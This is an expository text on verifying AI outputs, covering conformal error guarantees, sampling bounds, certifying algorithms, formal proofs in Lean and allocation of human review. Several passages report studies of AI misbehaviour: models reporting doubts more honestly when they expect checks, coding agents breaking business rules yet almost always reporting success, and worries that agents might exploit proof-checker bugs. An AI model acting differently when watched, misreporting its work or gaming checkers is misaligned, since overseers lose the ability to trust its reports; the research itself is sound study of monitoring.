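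*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) limits the share of bad outputs among those accepted, using a ranking argument much like the one for the 99 errors. Suppose people have checked 999 outputs and found 99 wrong, and 1,000 new ones are waiting. For each new output, the method counts how many of the 99 look at least as good, adds one and divides by 1,000. This gives a *conformal p-value*, which is small if a wrong output would rarely look so good. The method then accepts the largest group of k outputs whose p-values are all at most αk/1,000, where α is the target. With α = 5%, it can accept 20 outputs if they all look better than every known error, or 60 if at most two known errors look at least as good as the weakest of the 60.

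On average over many batches, at most 5% of the accepted outputs will be wrong. Random scores satisfy this guarantee too, but about 10% of any group chosen at random will be wrong, so here the method accepts almost nothing. Gui and colleagues applied the method to general questions and to X-ray reports. The share of outputs it accepts depends on how well the score separates good outputs from bad and on how many of the model's outputs are good.

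The type of guarantee can greatly affect that share. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) compared its own conformal method with Geifman and El-Yaniv's on programming problems, using a small Qwen model. The conformal method accepted every output, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's accepted 1%. Accepting everything meets the target only if the model's overall error rate is already low enough, so this was an easy case. One likely reason for the gap is that the conformal method limits only the average error rate over many batches, which is easier than meeting a limit with high probability for the particular threshold chosen. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) keeps the stronger, high-probability guarantee and works with any uncertainty score. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned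 Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that similar-looking methods may limit different quantities, and that good ranking alone does not guarantee any particular error rate among the selected answers.

Even a perfect score has to withhold a minimum share. Let μ be the error rate of all the outputs, α the target for accepted ones and w the share withheld. Accepted errors make up at most α(1 − w) of the batch and withheld errors at most w, so μ ≤ α(1 − w) + w. Rearranging gives

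w ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

To reach the 1% target in the batch with a 10% error rate, the system would have to flag at least 9.1% of outputs, or 91, and flagging 91 would be enough only if all of them were wrong.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this minimum to explain why certification so often fails. Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on tasks including question answering and extracting names from text. With error targets of 20% or less, the most successful method certified a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. None of those 80 exceeded its target on the test data. On one set of real search queries, the models were wrong 80% of the time, so any method with a target of 10% would have to withhold at least 78% of the answers. The same formula applies to current leading models, but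 their minimum is lower because they make fewer errors on such questions.

### Removing doubtful claims

Withholding a whole answer also discards its correct parts. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 split each of its answers into claims and score them, then removed every claim below a threshold. To set the threshold, they took answers that people had checked and found the lowest threshold for each that left only true claims. With 49 checked answers and a target of 80%, the method would use the 40th lowest of these values. By the same ranking argument as before, a new answer has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claim after filtering.

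Their best score counted how often a claim reappeared in five other answers to the same question. The table gives approximate results.

| GPT-4's task | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Search queries | 75% | 90% | three quarters |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | 90% |

Each row is based on only 50 answers, which Mohri and Hashimoto checked themselves after finding many mistakes in earlier labels by paid workers. They repeatedly split the answers in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, and the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. Filtering can also remove much of an answer's content. A request for a biography of John Estes produced descriptions of several people with that name, and filtering left only the description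 of the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes.

An empty answer contains no false claim, so it counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict targets often left answers empty or too vague to be useful, even though the models had been given a reference text containing the necessary information. They recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim, and whether what remains is enough to answer the question. They also found that a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims as well as, or better than, language models many times its size.

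In mathematical reasoning, removing one step can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to steps that depend on one another.

### Averages and individual cases

All of these guarantees are averages over cases. In the batch with 20 errors on routine tasks and 80 on unfamiliar ones, a miss rate of 5% means five missed errors. If all five are on routine tasks, the miss rate there is 25%, but the overall guarantee still holds. The missed errors are the ones with the lowest scores, so if the score measures the model's uncertainty, they are the errors it made with the most confidence.

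*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they were right for enough of the older patients. A patient would want a range with a 95% chance of being right for someone of their own age, history and symptoms.

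Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee this. When cases vary continuously, no past case is exactly like the new one, so past cases can't rule out a failure at that exact point. Barber and colleagues recount earlier proofs that a method with such a guarantee must give ranges of infinite average length at almost every point. The same reasoning applies to flags. Errors too rare to have appeared among the 99 could lie anywhere, so a flag that had to catch 95% of errors at every individual point would also have to mark about 95% of the correct outputs, making it no better than random scores.

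A weaker guarantee would cover every group that makes up at least 10% of the cases. One crude way to provide it is to reduce the overall failure rate from 5% to 0.5%. Even if all the failures fell in one such group, that group's failure rate would be at most 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction ranges, no method can do substantially better. For a flag, the crude approach would require at least 199 known errors and a threshold at the lowest of their scores, which would usually cause far more false alarms.

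People can get more useful guarantees if they name the groups in advance or assume that similar cases behave similarly. The simplest approach is to set a separate threshold for each group. A 5% limit then requires at least 19 known errors in every group, so rare types of task are the hardest to cover. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension of Mohri and Hashimoto's method to groups of prompts, and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a guarantee for each group. In the second paper, small groups get stricter thresholds and keep fewer claims.

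### Learning from true statements alone

The methods so far all start from errors that someone has labelled. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector could work without such labels. In their setup, a "language" is the set of all true statements in some possible world. The detector is given the list of possible languages but not told which one is real. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order an opponent chooses, and can check whether the AI model would ever produce a given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it is always right about whether the AI model produces any false statements.

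They prove that this is possible only if the detector could also work out which language is the real one, a problem that mathematicians have studied since the 1960s and found impossible for most collections of languages. Suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, and the AI model produces every whole number. An opponent shows the detector the number 1 repeatedly until it concludes that the limit is 1 and the model is making things up. The opponent then shows 2 until the detector reaches the same conclusion again, and so on. If the opponent continues forever, every number turns out to be true, and the detector has been wrong infinitely often. It has no way to distinguish a false statement from a true one it has not yet seen. (The paper's own example, the multiples of an unknown number, does not work, because the smallest number shown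 eventually reveals the answer.)

If the detector is given every statement with a label of true or false, it can always eventually determine whether the model ever makes an error, by repeatedly checking whether the model produces any of the false statements seen so far. This guarantee is weak because the detector may take any length of time to reach the right answer, with no guaranteed error rate in the meantime. It also doesn't cover whether a particular output is wrong.

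The proof assumes that every statement is either true or false, that the training examples contain no mistakes and that the detector has unlimited computing power. It also leaves out prompts. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make detection easier, so their negative result should also hold for real systems. But the result concerns detectors that must eventually make no mistakes for any language on the list, so it does not rule out a flag that misses 5% of errors. It also does not apply to a detector that can run a program or look something up.

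### The cost of proving that errors are rare

Labelled errors are hard to collect when a system makes few of them. At an error rate of 0.1%, finding 99 takes about 99,000 checks. A cheaper option is to check a random sample of the outputs that people plan to accept and hope to find no errors at all. With e = 0, Geifman and El-Yaniv's equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ for n checked outputs. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the solution is very close to

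b = 3/n

A team that uses all 150 of its checks this way and finds nothing wrong can therefore claim only that the error rate is below about 2%. It would need about 300 clean checks to certify a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to certify one below 0.1%. At ten minutes each, 3,000 checks take 500 hours.

The rule also assumes that the checks find no errors, and even a good system may fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, 3,000 checks have only a 22% chance of finding no errors. After one error, the team needs about 4,700 checks in total to support the same claim. It has to plan for that possibility in advance, because repeatedly extending a sample until the result looks good invalidates the calculation. The same arithmetic applies to the guarantees themselves. Over five repetitions of Kotte's experiment, one of the three methods exceeded its target in only one of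 261 certified cases, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.1%.

Supporting a claim that at most 0.1% of accepted outputs are wrong takes 3,000 checks that find no errors, however good the error score is. A better score can make the accepted outputs more accurate, which improves the chance that the checks find no errors. For errors that would do serious harm, 0.1% may be far too high, and a limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000 checks.

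### When new cases differ from old ones

All of these calculations assume exchangeability or a slightly stronger version of it, and a change of task can break that assumption. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset, such as trivia, and used them on another, such as real search queries. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. Dovelos's conformal intervals failed in the same way outside the training range.

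Adjusting the threshold as results come in can help if the change is gradual. In another of Kotte's tests, which used articles in order of publication and questions grouped by source, a fixed threshold exceeded its target in 15 of 25 cases and an adjustable one in only one. But on entirely new datasets, the adjustable threshold did no better than the fixed one. A stricter monitor had no violations in the same 16 trials because it withheld any answer it could not certify. It needed feedback on whether withheld answers were correct as well as accepted ones, and Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the error rate under arbitrary changes with feedback on accepted answers alone. Reviewers who open only flagged work, by contrast, never find out how many of the accepted outputs are wrong.

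Replacing the model can also invalidate the threshold, even if the new model is better. Suppose the old model made 100 errors and the flag missed five. If the new model makes only 20 of those errors, including the five that the flag missed, the miss rate rises from 5% to 25%. Chen and colleagues set thresholds on claims from GPT-4 and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most noticeably in mathematics.

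They also replaced some of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. Factual accuracy dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose. Accuracy returned to the target when they also put enough false claims into the checked answers, but many more answers came out empty. So recalibration can restore a guarantee when people know what has changed, but it cannot make the score better at detecting the new errors.

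A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test is harder to correct for. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. If a model reports its doubts more honestly when it expects someone to check, the 99 errors from testing will have higher scores than similar errors in ordinary use. The threshold will then be too high, and more than 5% of the new errors will go unflagged. Collecting 99,000 errors from the same tests would not help, because it would only measure the miss rate under test conditions more precisely. The known errors would have to come from ordinary work, in which the model cannot tell which outputs people will check.

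## When can an answer be checked against the problem itself?

Testing an answer against the problem itself doesn't require a collection of known errors. One such test is to calculate the residual, which measures how far an answer is from satisfying an equation. Substituting 1.4 into x² = 2 leaves a residual of 0.04, whether the 1.4 came from a person, a finite element program or a language model, and however sure the source was. Because the test isn't learned from data, it has no training range outside which it becomes unreliable. But someone must state the problem exactly, and the test is only useful if checking takes much less work than solving the problem again.

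### Testing a product without multiplying

Suppose a program multiplies two n × n tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and returns C as the product. Checking C by multiplying A and B again would double the work and might repeat any mistake. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster test. The checker picks a column r of n random numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and computes Br, then A(Br) and Cr. If A(Br) and Cr differ, C is wrong.

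For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), so the check finds the error. The results also differ for r = (1, 1) but match for (0, 0) and (1, 0), so one round with a random r catches this error half the time.

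To check whether AB = C for n × n matrices, each round picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. A correct product always passes. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is d × r_j plus a sum that doesn't involve r_j. Changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes that entry by d, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. Each round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, the 20 rounds need at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the ordinary way of computing the product.

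These probabilities come from the checker's own random numbers, not from a sample of past outputs, so they hold for every wrong C, even one an opponent chose to be hard to catch. They require only that C be final before the checker picks r. A program given r in advance could return a wrong C for which Dr is zero. If 10% of a program's products were wrong, at most about one in nine million of the products that passed 20 rounds would be wrong. Supporting that claim by sampling would take about 28 million checks with no errors.

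### Programs that check their work

Blum and Kannan (1989) began a general theory of such tests in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Their checker examines a program's answer to one input, and may run the program on other inputs. With high probability, it must accept if the program is right on every input and reject if the program is wrong on this one. It may do either if this answer is right but the program is wrong elsewhere, so a rejection indicates only that the program is wrong on some input.

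One of their checkers tests programs that compare networks of points and lines. Two networks are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Suppose a program answers that G and H are not isomorphic. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to G. A correct program will answer yes if the checker picked G and no if it picked H. But if G and H are isomorphic, the program can't tell which one was picked, so its answer can match the secret choice only half the time. Twenty rounds again make it very unlikely that an error will go unnoticed, whereas repeating the original question would only have produced the same wrong answer.

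A *certifying algorithm* returns evidence, called a witness, that makes each answer easier to check. For the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, it could return 18 with the multipliers 4 and −5. The user checks that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Given that equation, any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the multipliers.

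In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms. Blum and Kannan had allowed complicated checkers and assumed that they worked. McConnell and colleagues insist that the check be simple and that users understand why the witness proves the answer, because otherwise the bugs could move into the checker. A faulty witness can still cause the user to reject a correct answer, and for some problems a good witness is hard to find. For instance, ordinary algorithms could decide very quickly whether a network stays connected after losing any two points, but the best certifying algorithm they knew was much slower on large networks.

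### Seventeen million lines of proof

A formal proof is also a witness. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the most popular system among mathematicians, a small program called the kernel does the checking. Formal proofs used to be very slow to write, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

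On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function closely tied to the prime numbers have real part ½, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean. At two seconds a line, one person would need about 1,180 eight-hour days to read it. One independent proof checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

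The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) According to the certification, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two separate tools had also confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and experts had vetted that statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the statement more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an added axiom that assumes the result.

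*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code's 175,187 files, identifies two that contain the whole claim. Someone who wants to know what Alpöge and Claude proved can read those two files and the definitions they use. The other files supply the proof, which checkers can verify without relying on Claude's confidence.

The checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but responded to the worry with a checker that is formally proven, relative to standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

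### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply the same idea to trained models. A *self-proving model* gives an answer y to a question x, then responds to a series of queries from a verifier, which accepts or rejects the answer. The verifier is an ordinary program that a person has written for one kind of problem, with a proof that it meets two conditions. Some prover must be able to convince it of every correct answer. It must also be *sound*, which means that

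P(verifier accepts y) ≤ s

for every question, every wrong answer y and every possible prover, even one with unlimited computing power that knows how the verifier works. The number s is the soundness error, and more rounds of questions can usually make it tiny.

The guarantee for the model itself is weaker. A model is *β-self-proving* if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β, averaged over questions from a given source. At most a share s of its answers can be both wrong and accepted, so at least β − s of them are right. Developers can train a model to be self-proving by having it imitate successful exchanges with the verifier or by rewarding it when the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. Multipliers like 4 and −5 are a natural proof for this task.

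In the batch of 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, suppose s is one in a million and the model can prove 850 of its 900 right answers. The verifier would then reject 150 outputs, which is exactly the review budget, and the chance that any of the 100 wrong answers gets through would be at most one in 10,000. If the next batch is unfamiliar and the model can prove only 300 answers, people will have 700 to review, but a wrong answer will be just as unlikely to pass. The increase in rejections would also be a sign of trouble, whereas Dovelos's conformal intervals missed every true value outside the training range without any such sign.

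Soundness works like a reliability bound, since it covers every individual case, but the limit on false alarms holds only on average.

The guarantee disappears if a language model replaces the hand-written verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that such a verifier may reject good arguments or accept flawed ones on subjects near the limit of its competence, so the paper tests whether the verifier's verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones instead of claiming soundness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps one model's answer fixed and trains another to write a checkable proof of it. This separates finding the answer from explaining it, but still requires a verifier that false proofs can't fool. People are imperfect verifiers too, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most research either uses verification for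 training or assumes that the checker is correct.

### Proving the wrong thing

A proof establishes only the statement as written. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

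People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author required the numbers to be positive but also required c to be smaller than a, a short proof would pass every checker and establish nothing of interest.

Real formal proofs can also cover less than a reader assumes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with such code, Xena found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily think so. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the code proves a corollary but not the main result.

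Checking the statement can be a large job in itself. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof, and its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the AI proved the theorem from them. This is decent evidence, though not proof, because a random mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false.

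A proof about a program can also leave out part of what the program is meant to do. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a May talk by Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, describes how an AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers data smaller than about 1.07 billion bytes, though de Moura's March talk, also called *Lean* (2026), had described the proof as covering every possible input. The theorem also doesn't require the compressed data to be any smaller than the original, so a program that left the data unchanged would satisfy it.

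A witness can fail because the input isn't what the checker assumes. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly discarding the half that can't contain it. If it looks for 8 in the list 8, 2, 5, 11, 14, it compares 8 with 5, then with 11, and reports that 8 is missing because 8 falls between the neighbours 5 and 11. That would be a valid witness if the list were sorted. McConnell and colleagues explain that detecting every unsorted list would generally mean reading the whole list, which binary search is designed to avoid.

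Test suites leave wider gaps, because each test covers one case that somebody thought of. Bun's million automatic checks missed 19 regressions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) add in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that many failures of complex systems come from unexpected interactions among parts that all meet their requirements, and that the requirements may be faulty.

### Code that runs and rules it breaks

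*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested what agents do when the software checks their code but not whether the work achieves its purpose. The researchers set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program businesses use to manage sales, stock and staff, and gave agents 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. In one, the agent had to supply 40 office chairs to one customer and 30 to another, each with a deadline and a budget, while keeping a profit margin of at least 25% and purchasing costs as low as possible. The agents used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and wrote code to change the company's records. A separate program then compared the records with a description of the correct result.

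Claude scored above 80% on simple tasks such as creating orders and invoices. On harder tasks, the agents broke rules without noticing. One agent had to buy only from American suppliers. The database listed each supplier's country, but the agent's code instead searched the suppliers' names for words such as "American" or "Northern". Another agent had to write off circuit boards with water damage. It assumed they were in a fridge, searched for a fridge that didn't exist, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. A third ignored a rule that days off must be consecutive.

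The agents almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the agents get. A wrong field name stops the code with an error message, but buying from the wrong supplier produces no message. They suggest that training on code may also teach agents to treat a task as finished once the code runs. The study gives no figure for "almost always" and tested only two models, so it can't show how common the problem is now. But the explanation isn't specific to those models, and a more capable agent would still get no error message when it broke a business rule.

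Many of these rules could have had a check, such as a short query that lists every supplier outside the United States. Even "as cheap as possible" sometimes has a witness, a proof that anyone can check without searching through other plans. Suppose a company needs 30 chairs, and one supplier sells up to 20 at $100 each while another sells any number at $120. An agent buys 20 from the first and 10 from the second, for $3,200. Thirty chairs at $120 would cost $3,600, and a plan saves $20 on each of at most 20 cheaper chairs, so no plan can cost less than $3,600 − $400 = $3,200. McConnell and colleagues trace the general method, linear programming duality, to the 1950s. Somebody still has to write the rule down, and an agent that misunderstood it might write a check with the same misunderstanding.

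### How much of the work can a check cover?

The table lists common kinds of work in rough order of how much a check can settle, from the strongest checks to the weakest.

| Work | Available check | What can still be wrong after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | The formal statement may not mean what people intended |
| Code | Tests, sometimes a proof | Untested cases and requirements nobody wrote down |
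| Factual claims | A source or a measurement | The source may be wrong or out of date, or the answer may omit something important |
| Research judgement | Expert opinion, later results | The experts may share a mistake, and later results may come too late |

A single piece of work often contains several kinds of claims. A report on a new drug might include a calculation that a program can repeat, a trial result that a reader can look up, and a conclusion that the drug is worth developing. The conclusion can be wrong even if the calculation and the trial result are correct.

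### Work with no crisp check

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) contrast *crisp* tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, with *fuzzy* tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. They focus on the hardest cases, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

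Bowkis and colleagues' main example is a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make more advanced AI safe. This research would produce an overall assessment of how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how informative these are. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent tried to deceive anyone. Training agents on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

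Science has often recovered from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety can't rely on correcting mistakes this way, because the first clear evidence of a mistake might be harm from a system already in use. Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, and doesn't measure how often such mistakes would occur.

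A common way to check fuzzy work is to break it into parts that people can verify. *Trust but Verify* explains that this helps because deciding whether one step follows from the last is much easier than judging a whole answer. A formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an extreme case, since a computer could check every step and people would only have to judge the statement. Even in less formal work, breaking up the task can expose wrong calculations, missing sources and experiments that didn't test what they were meant to.

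Even when every part of an answer has been checked, combining the parts can introduce an error. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system, and reviewers have confirmed that figure for every test. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss the system is 0.1%. But suppose half of each test's 10% comes from a shared assumption. The assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and all three tests fail if it is. The chance that all three miss the system is then about 5%, or 50 times as high.

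Bowkis and colleagues say that existing ways of breaking up such tasks have no good solution to this problem. The problem may be worse when AI agents do the research, because agents that share training data and methods are more likely to make the same mistakes. Checking each test more carefully would not help, because the error is in the assumption that the tests are independent. A reviewer has to work out what the three tests have in common, which is another fuzzy task.

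## How should flags direct scarce human review?

When an answer can't be checked mechanically, a person has to read it, and most batches contain more answers than people can read. Engineers who solve equations numerically on a mesh have a similar shortage of computing time. Refining the whole mesh is wasteful if most of the error comes from a few elements, so an adaptive program solves the equation, estimates the error on each element, marks the elements with large estimates, refines only those and starts again.

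### Marking a fixed share of the error

The usual rule for choosing elements is *Dörfler marking*. The user picks a share θ between 0 and 1, and the program marks the smallest set of elements that satisfies

Σ η_K² (marked elements) ≥ θ × Σ η_K² (all elements)

For example, if five elements have squared indicators of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5, a θ of 0.6 marks the first two, which make up 70% of the total. A θ of 0.9 marks the first four.

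Carstensen, Feischl and colleagues proved in *Axioms of Adaptivity* (2013) that this loop works if the estimator meets four conditions. On elements that the program leaves alone, the indicators may change only in proportion to the change in the solution. On refined elements, they must shrink by a fixed factor, with a similar allowance for the change in the solution. The changes from round to round must add up roughly as in Pythagoras's theorem, so that later rounds don't undo earlier ones. Finally, the indicators on the refined elements and a few neighbours must limit how much the refinement changes the solution, which implies an ordinary reliability bound. When all four conditions hold, the estimate shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence, and the true error must shrink with it.

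The proof does not need an efficiency bound, because false alarms waste computing time but the loop still converges. Missed errors are more serious. For the string with load 64π² sin(8πx), comparing the two flat solutions gives every element an indicator of zero, so the program would mark nothing and stop.

The same rule can select AI outputs if each output's chance of being wrong replaces the squared indicator. Suppose a well-calibrated system gives 100 of the 1,000 outputs a 45% chance of error, 200 a 10% chance and 700 a 5% chance, for a total of 100 expected errors. The smallest set expected to contain half of them is the 100 most doubtful outputs plus 50 from the middle group, which exactly matches the review budget of 150. A set containing 80% would need 600 outputs. If the system gave every output a 10% chance, a set containing half the errors would need 500.

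A program that adaptively refines a mesh can repeat its loop as often as necessary, so a false alarm only delays it. Reviewers with 150 checks get one round, so each correct output they check leaves one fewer check for the wrong ones. Refining a mesh element also reliably reduces its error, whereas a reviewer may look at a wrong output and miss the mistake.

### What 150 checks can find

The table shows how many of the 100 errors reviewers would find if they opened the 150 outputs with the highest error scores and recognised every error they saw. As before, it assumes that the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width.

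| AUROC of the flag | Errors found | Errors left | Error rate in the other 850 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (random choice) | 15 | 85 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 24 | 76 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 41 | 59 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 68 | 32 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 81 | 19 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 96 | 4 | 0.5% |

GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for its own patches had an AUROC of 0.58, which would find about 22 errors, only seven more than random choice.

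The number of errors reviewers find also depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose a flag gives 50 of the errors the highest score and every other output the same lower score. Its AUROC is 0.75, but reviewers would find 50 errors in their first 50 checks and about five more by choosing the other 100 at random, for a total of about 55, compared with 41 in the table. A team that knows it can check 150 outputs should therefore measure how many errors appear in the top 150 instead of relying on AUROC.

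### Errors that cost more

The table counts every error equally. If some errors do more damage than others, reviewers should rank outputs by expected loss, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it would do. A hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs with 100 expected errors shows how much this can change which outputs get reviewed.

| Outputs | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected loss per output |
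|---|---|---|---|
| 150 summaries | 40% | $100 | $40 |
| 100 payments | 10% | $5,000 | $500 |
| 750 routine records | 4% | $100 | $4 |

Reviewers who choose outputs by the chance of error alone would read all 150 summaries, find 60 errors and save $6,000. Reviewers who choose by expected loss would read all 100 payments and 50 summaries. They would find only 30 errors but save $52,000.

When some errors cost more than others, calibration affects which outputs get reviewed. Suppose the system gives each payment a 0.5% chance of error instead of 10%. The expected loss per payment would then appear to be $25, less than for a summary, so reviewers would open no payments. The system would still predict 90.5 errors in a batch that contains 100, an effectivity index of 0.91, so a check on the whole batch would not reveal the problem.

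Review time also matters. If a payment takes ten minutes to check and a summary takes one, the expected saving is $50 per minute for payments and $40 for summaries, which is nearly equal. Someone also has to supply the cost of each error. For a single step in an agent's work, that cost depends on how the step affects the final result, which is what adjoint weights measure for an equation.

### Checking work that nobody flagged

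A reviewer who opens only flagged outputs learns about false alarms but not about missed errors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the system missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the system's overall performance.

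To find missed errors, reviewers have to spend part of the budget on unflagged outputs chosen at random. With a flag that has an AUROC of 0.9, the 120 highest-scoring outputs contain about 62 errors. If reviewers pick their other 30 checks at random from the remaining 880 outputs, they will find about one more, for a total of 63. Spending all 150 checks on the highest scores would have found 68, so the random checks mean finding about five fewer errors. In return, they give an estimate:

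missed errors ≈ 880 × (errors found in random checks / 30)

An estimate from one batch is very rough. If reviewers find one error in 30 random checks, the estimate is 29 missed errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 150. Pooling ten similar batches narrows the interval. If reviewers find 13 errors in 300 random checks, the estimate is 38 missed errors per batch, with an interval of roughly 20 to 65.

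Reviewers can randomly check a larger share of some unflagged outputs than others. If they check 20 of 80 unflagged payments and 10 of the 800 other unflagged outputs, they can count each error in a payment as four and each error elsewhere as 80. This gives them more information about payments without biasing the estimated total number of errors.

Some schemes instead reduce review based on case count. People check every case at first, then only a sample once enough cases have gone well. If 500 checks find no errors, the 3/n rule puts the error rate below about 0.6%. Confident errors cannot distort this figure because the scheme ignores the system's own scores. However, a clean record on 500 routine cases is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. The count is also a poor guide after a model change, so the sampling has to continue.

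### When would a person do better?

Ranking outputs by their chance of error assumes that the reviewer will be right. In *learning to defer*, developers train a rule that takes the person's accuracy into account as well. The benefit of handing over a case is

benefit = (P(person is right) − P(system is right)) × cost of an error − cost of the person's time

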